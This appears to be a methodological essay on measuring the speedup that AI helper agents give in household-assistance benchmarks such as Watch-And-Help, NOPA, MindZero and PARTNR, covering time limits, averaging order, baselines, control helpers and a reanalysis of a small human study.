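A failed episode stops at the time limit, so its true length is unknown. Suppose the main agent alone takes 80, 100 and 200 steps on three tasks. With a helper, it takes 60 and 80 steps on the first two and fails the third. If the tester leaves out the failure, the average speedup is 29%. If the tester counts it as 250 steps, the time limit, the third speedup is −20% and the average falls to 13%. Even 13% may be too high, because the pair might have needed 400 steps or never finished.

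The limit can also make a good helper look worse. If the main agent would need 400 steps alone and the pair needs 200, the true speedup is 100%. The recorded speedup is 250/200 − 1 = 25%, because the solo run stops at 250 steps.

A short average episode can also go with a low success rate. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the GPT-3.5 helper had the shortest average episode of any helper that wasn't given the partner's true goal, at 22.9 steps, but it succeeded in only 34.5% of episodes. Their own full model averaged 24.7 steps and succeeded in 48.3%. If every failure ran to the 30-step limit, the successful episodes took about 9 steps with GPT-3.5 and 19 with the full model. These averages don't show whether GPT-3.5 worked faster or succeeded mainly on the easy episodes.

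Averaging speedups can make a helper look useful when it saves no steps overall. Suppose a helper cuts one task from 200 steps to 100 and stretches another from 100 to 200. The speedups are +100% and −50%, which average +25%, but the two tasks take 300 steps in total with or without the helper. Dividing total steps without help by total steps with help avoids this, though long tasks then count for more than short ones. A tester can report both figures.

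The order of averaging can change which of two teams shows the larger improvement. In the TDW-MAT food tasks, a planner paired with CoELA delivered 79% of the objects, and two CoELA agents delivered 82%. The reported efficiency improvements over one planner are 39% and 38%, respectively, so the team that delivered more has the lower improvement. Applying the formula to the reported averages instead gives 38% and 40%. Zhang and colleagues probably calculated the improvement for each episode and then averaged.

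### What the main agent is compared with

In Watch-And-Help and the NOPA paper, $L_{\text{alone}}$ is the time the main agent takes by itself. In the MindZero paper, Zhang and colleagues define it as the time taken when the helper stays still. A motionless helper can slow the main agent by blocking a doorway or the fridge. Suppose the main agent takes 100 steps alone, 105 with a motionless helper and 84 with an active one. The speedup is 19% relative to working alone and 25% relative to working with the motionless helper.

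Comparing a helper with a motionless one shows what its actions contribute, but someone deciding whether to have a robot in the kitchen needs a comparison with no robot. Zhang and colleagues describe the baseline in their human study as a single person without assistance, which may not be the same as their simulated baseline.

The rule for ending an episode also affects the step count. A Watch-And-Help episode ends as soon as the last predicate becomes true. In PARTNR's tests with two language-model agents, an episode ends when both agents declare they are done or reach a limit, so an agent that keeps tidying after the job is finished adds steps.

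### Thinking time and the person's own effort

Counting simulated steps leaves out the time a helper takes to decide. Suppose a person takes one step per second and the helper needs three seconds to choose each action. In the simulator, both move once per turn, so each takes 40 steps while the helper fetches a plate. In a real kitchen, the person would take 120 steps in that time and would probably have fetched the plate already. A tester can check for this by recording the seconds per decision and rerunning the test with the helper acting only on every third step.

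Speedup also measures how long the job takes, regardless of who does the work. If a person sits down for 40 steps while the helper carries on, and the job still takes 100 steps, the speedup is zero even though the person has done much less. The main agent in Watch-And-Help is a planner that never pauses, so the length of the job and the agent's own work are nearly the same. They differ when a partner has to wait, like the child who can't reach the shelf.

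*Assistance Without Interruption* measures the person's effort directly. Alongside task success, it reports HumanStepSaved, the number of steps the person takes alone minus the number they take with the robot's help. The score isn't adjusted for task length, so saving five steps counts the same on a ten-step task as on a long one. The person follows a fixed script and the robot must never block them, so the benchmark gives a helper little opportunity to get in the way. A helper that scores well could still hinder someone who has to react to it.

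*PARTNR* instead measures *task offloading*, the share of subtasks the robot completes in successful episodes. Its human tests, with 129 participants and 1,000 tasks, show why this share is a poor measure of help by itself. In one condition a person worked alone, and in the others a second person or a language model controlled the robot. The speedups below are ratios of the paper's average step counts.

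| Team | Success rate | Steps | Speedup over one person | Subtasks done by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – | – |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | +29% | 59% |
| Person and Llama 3.1 (70B) | 91% | 4,268 | −29% | 16% |
| Person and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) | 92% | 3,443 | −12% | 26% |

The language models did some of the work but made the job slower. With the larger model, people did 84% of the subtasks, and the job took 40% more steps than one person needed alone. The success rate barely changed, so reporting only success and offloading would have made these robots look mildly useful. The smaller model runs 8.6 times as fast, which may partly explain why people did better with it. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may coordinate better.

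*PARTNR* also reports *extraneous effort*, the share of successful actions that didn't advance the task. It was 15% for two people, 12–13% for a person with a model and 9% for one person alone. The two-person team was the fastest despite having the highest share, so some duplicated work seems normal when working together. A tester shouldn't treat this share as a measure of harm unless the job also takes longer.

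### Why the published speedups can't be ranked

The planner helper in Watch-And-Help reached a speedup of 0.21 on mixed activities, and the best MindZero model reached 0.191 in its household test. The tests behind these two similar numbers differ in almost every respect, and the NOPA paper's 1.29 for a planner with the true goal comes from a third set of conditions.

| | Watch-And-Help | NOPA | MindZero |
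|---|---|---|---|
| What the helper knows about the goal | One earlier demonstration | Nothing at the start | Nothing at the start |
| What the agents can see | Their own room | The whole home | Part of the home, according to the paper, though its example prompt covers every room |
| Baseline | Main agent alone | Main agent alone | Motionless helper |
| Episodes and runs | 100 per test set, five runs | 100, three runs | 16, three runs |
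| Activities | Five, including reading | Five, including snacks | Four |

The difference in what the agents can see probably matters most. In Watch-And-Help, a helper can save time by shortening the main agent's search, whereas in NOPA's tests it can help only by sharing the carrying. The hidden goal also matters, since the Watch-And-Help helper can start at the first step while NOPA's often has to watch first. The published speedups don't show how much each effect contributes.

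The maximum speedup also differs between tests. Two equal workers who split a job perfectly finish in half the time, a speedup of 100%, but NOPA's true-goal planner reached 129%. The helper may have started nearer to some of the objects, or a few episodes with very large ratios may have raised the average.

A tester can estimate how much of the possible gain a helper achieves by running the true-goal planner on the same episodes. If that planner had a speedup of 1.29, it would save 56% of the steps. A helper with a speedup of 0.197 would save 16.5%, or 29% of what was possible. Dividing the speedups themselves would give only 15%, so the report should specify which calculation it uses. Neither calculation works if the planner's result comes from another paper.

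Puig and colleagues tested the Watch-And-Help approach, in which the helper acts on its single best guess of the goal, on the same episodes as NOPA and found it slower than NOPA. This is the only fair comparison between the two.

### Helpers that should fail

The easiest way to see whether a helper does harm is to compare it with helpers that know nothing about the main agent's goal. Watch-And-Help used two of these, one that took random actions and one that was a competent planner with a random goal.

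The random-goal planner made things worse than having no helper. It often undid what the main agent had just done, and conflicts appeared in 40% of all episodes and in 65% of those about putting away groceries or preparing a meal. The rate is probably higher for these tasks because all seven grocery items can also be part of a meal, so a helper with the wrong goal will often try to put the same item in a different place. The planner's skill makes this worse, because a less capable helper would rarely manage to move the item.

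These rates come from tests with the simulated main agent, and real people worked around such a helper better.

The average can hide this kind of harm. In MindZero's household test, a random goal gave a speedup of −2.2%, which looks harmless. An average near zero could mean that the helper did almost nothing, or that it helped a lot in some episodes and hurt in others. Two more figures would distinguish these cases: the share of episodes that took longer than the baseline, and the number of finished placements that the helper undid. A program can compute the second from the scene graph. Let $m_i(t) = \min(N_i(s_t), n_i)$ be the number of objects that count towards predicate $i$ at step $t$, up to the number the goal requires. The total undone is then

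$$U = \sum_t \sum_i \max\big(m_i(t-1) - m_i(t),\, 0\big).$$

In the wine glass loop, $U$ rises by one each time the glass leaves the dinner table. Taking away a third plate when the goal needs only two does not change $U$. The log also has to record which agent moved the object, since the main agent sometimes puts down a book to fetch something else.

The random-action helper sometimes sped up the task by opening containers, but it made no significant difference overall (p = .17). It is a useful control, because a helper that does no better has shown no sign of understanding the goal. Opening containers should no longer help in Online Watch-And-Help, where the main agent already knows what is in every cupboard.

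Random actions can help much more when the partner is nearly stuck. In the CHAIC task with obstacles, the wheelchair user delivered 7% of the objects alone, 21% with a random helper and 42% with the GPT-4 helper. GPT-4 added 35 percentage points over the user working alone, but only 21 over the random helper.

Each control tests for something different:

| Control helper | What it shows |
|---|---|
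| Stands still | Whether a second body gets in the way |
| Takes random actions | How much help needs no understanding of the goal |
| Pursues a random goal | How much a wrong inference costs |
| Knows the true goal | How much better inference could still add |

### MindZero's study with people

Zhang and colleagues tested MindZero with 12 students at Johns Hopkins University, who played the main agent in four household tasks. The students worked alone or with a helper whose goals came from Qwen3-4B without MindZero's training, Qwen3-4B with it, or Gemini 3 Flash. The helpers were otherwise identical. Each session took about an hour.

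The table gives the average steps, with the speedup in brackets.

| Task | Alone | Untrained Qwen3-4B | MindZero | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 56 (+23.7%) | 51 (+37.5%) | 50 (+38.4%) |
| 5 | 47 | 58 (−18.5%) | 44 (+7.6%) | 39 (+21.6%) |
| 8 | 47 | 43 (+9.2%) | 41 (+15.5%) | 44 (+7.6%) |
| 13 | 114 | 119 (−3.9%) | 97 (+18.3%) | 91 (+26.1%) |
| Average speedup | – | +2.6% | +19.7% | +23.4% |

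The untrained model slowed people down on two of the four tasks, although its average of +2.6% makes it look slightly useful or neutral. On task 5, people needed 11 more steps with the model than without it, but the gain on task 3 offset this loss in the average.

The speedups don't quite match the step counts because of rounding. For MindZero on task 3, 70/51 − 1 is 37.3%, but the printed figure is 37.5%. If the averages came from three runs totalling 209 and 152 steps, they would be 69.67 and 50.67 before rounding, and the speedup would be exactly 37.5%.

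The other eleven speedups also come out exactly if each average covers three runs. The study would then have had 48 runs, or four per person, which fits with each participant doing each task once. On that reading, every speedup compares three people working alone with three different people working with a helper, so one person who was slow with the interface could shift the value in a table cell.

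In the reconstructed totals for the twelve runs per condition, people took 835 steps alone and 829 with the untrained model. That is a speedup of 0.7%, compared with the printed average of 2.6%. The totals give speedups of 20.0% for MindZero and 24.4% for Gemini, both close to the printed averages.

Zhang and colleagues compared MindZero and Gemini across the four tasks and found no significant difference (p = .24). Repeating their test from the table gives .24 for a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction, and about .49 for the more usual two-sided test. Both are far from significant. But a 95% interval for Gemini's lead runs from about −11 to +19 percentage points, so the results don't establish that the two helpers are equally good.

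The evidence that MindZero beats working alone is weaker than its 19.7% average suggests, because the interval runs from roughly zero to 40%. The comparison with the untrained model is stronger, since MindZero was faster on all four tasks, by 17 points on average, with an interval of about 3 to 31 points. Four tasks are too few to show how often a helper like this slows someone down. Because the results are step counts, a participant who found the helper annoying but finished quickly would count as a success.

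### What to report

A reader can judge a helper's performance, and recalculate it on another scale, if the report gives:

- the success rate with and without the helper, the time limit, and how the averages treat failed episodes;
- the average steps in both conditions as well as any ratio, with its formula and the order of averaging;
- whether the baseline had no helper or a motionless one, and what each agent could see;
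- the share of episodes in which the helper made the job slower, and the worst slowdown;
- how many finished placements the helper undid;
- results on the same episodes for helpers with random actions, a random goal and the true goal;
- the numbers of tasks, runs and people, with an interval around each average;
- the seconds the helper took per decision, and how many steps the person took themselves.
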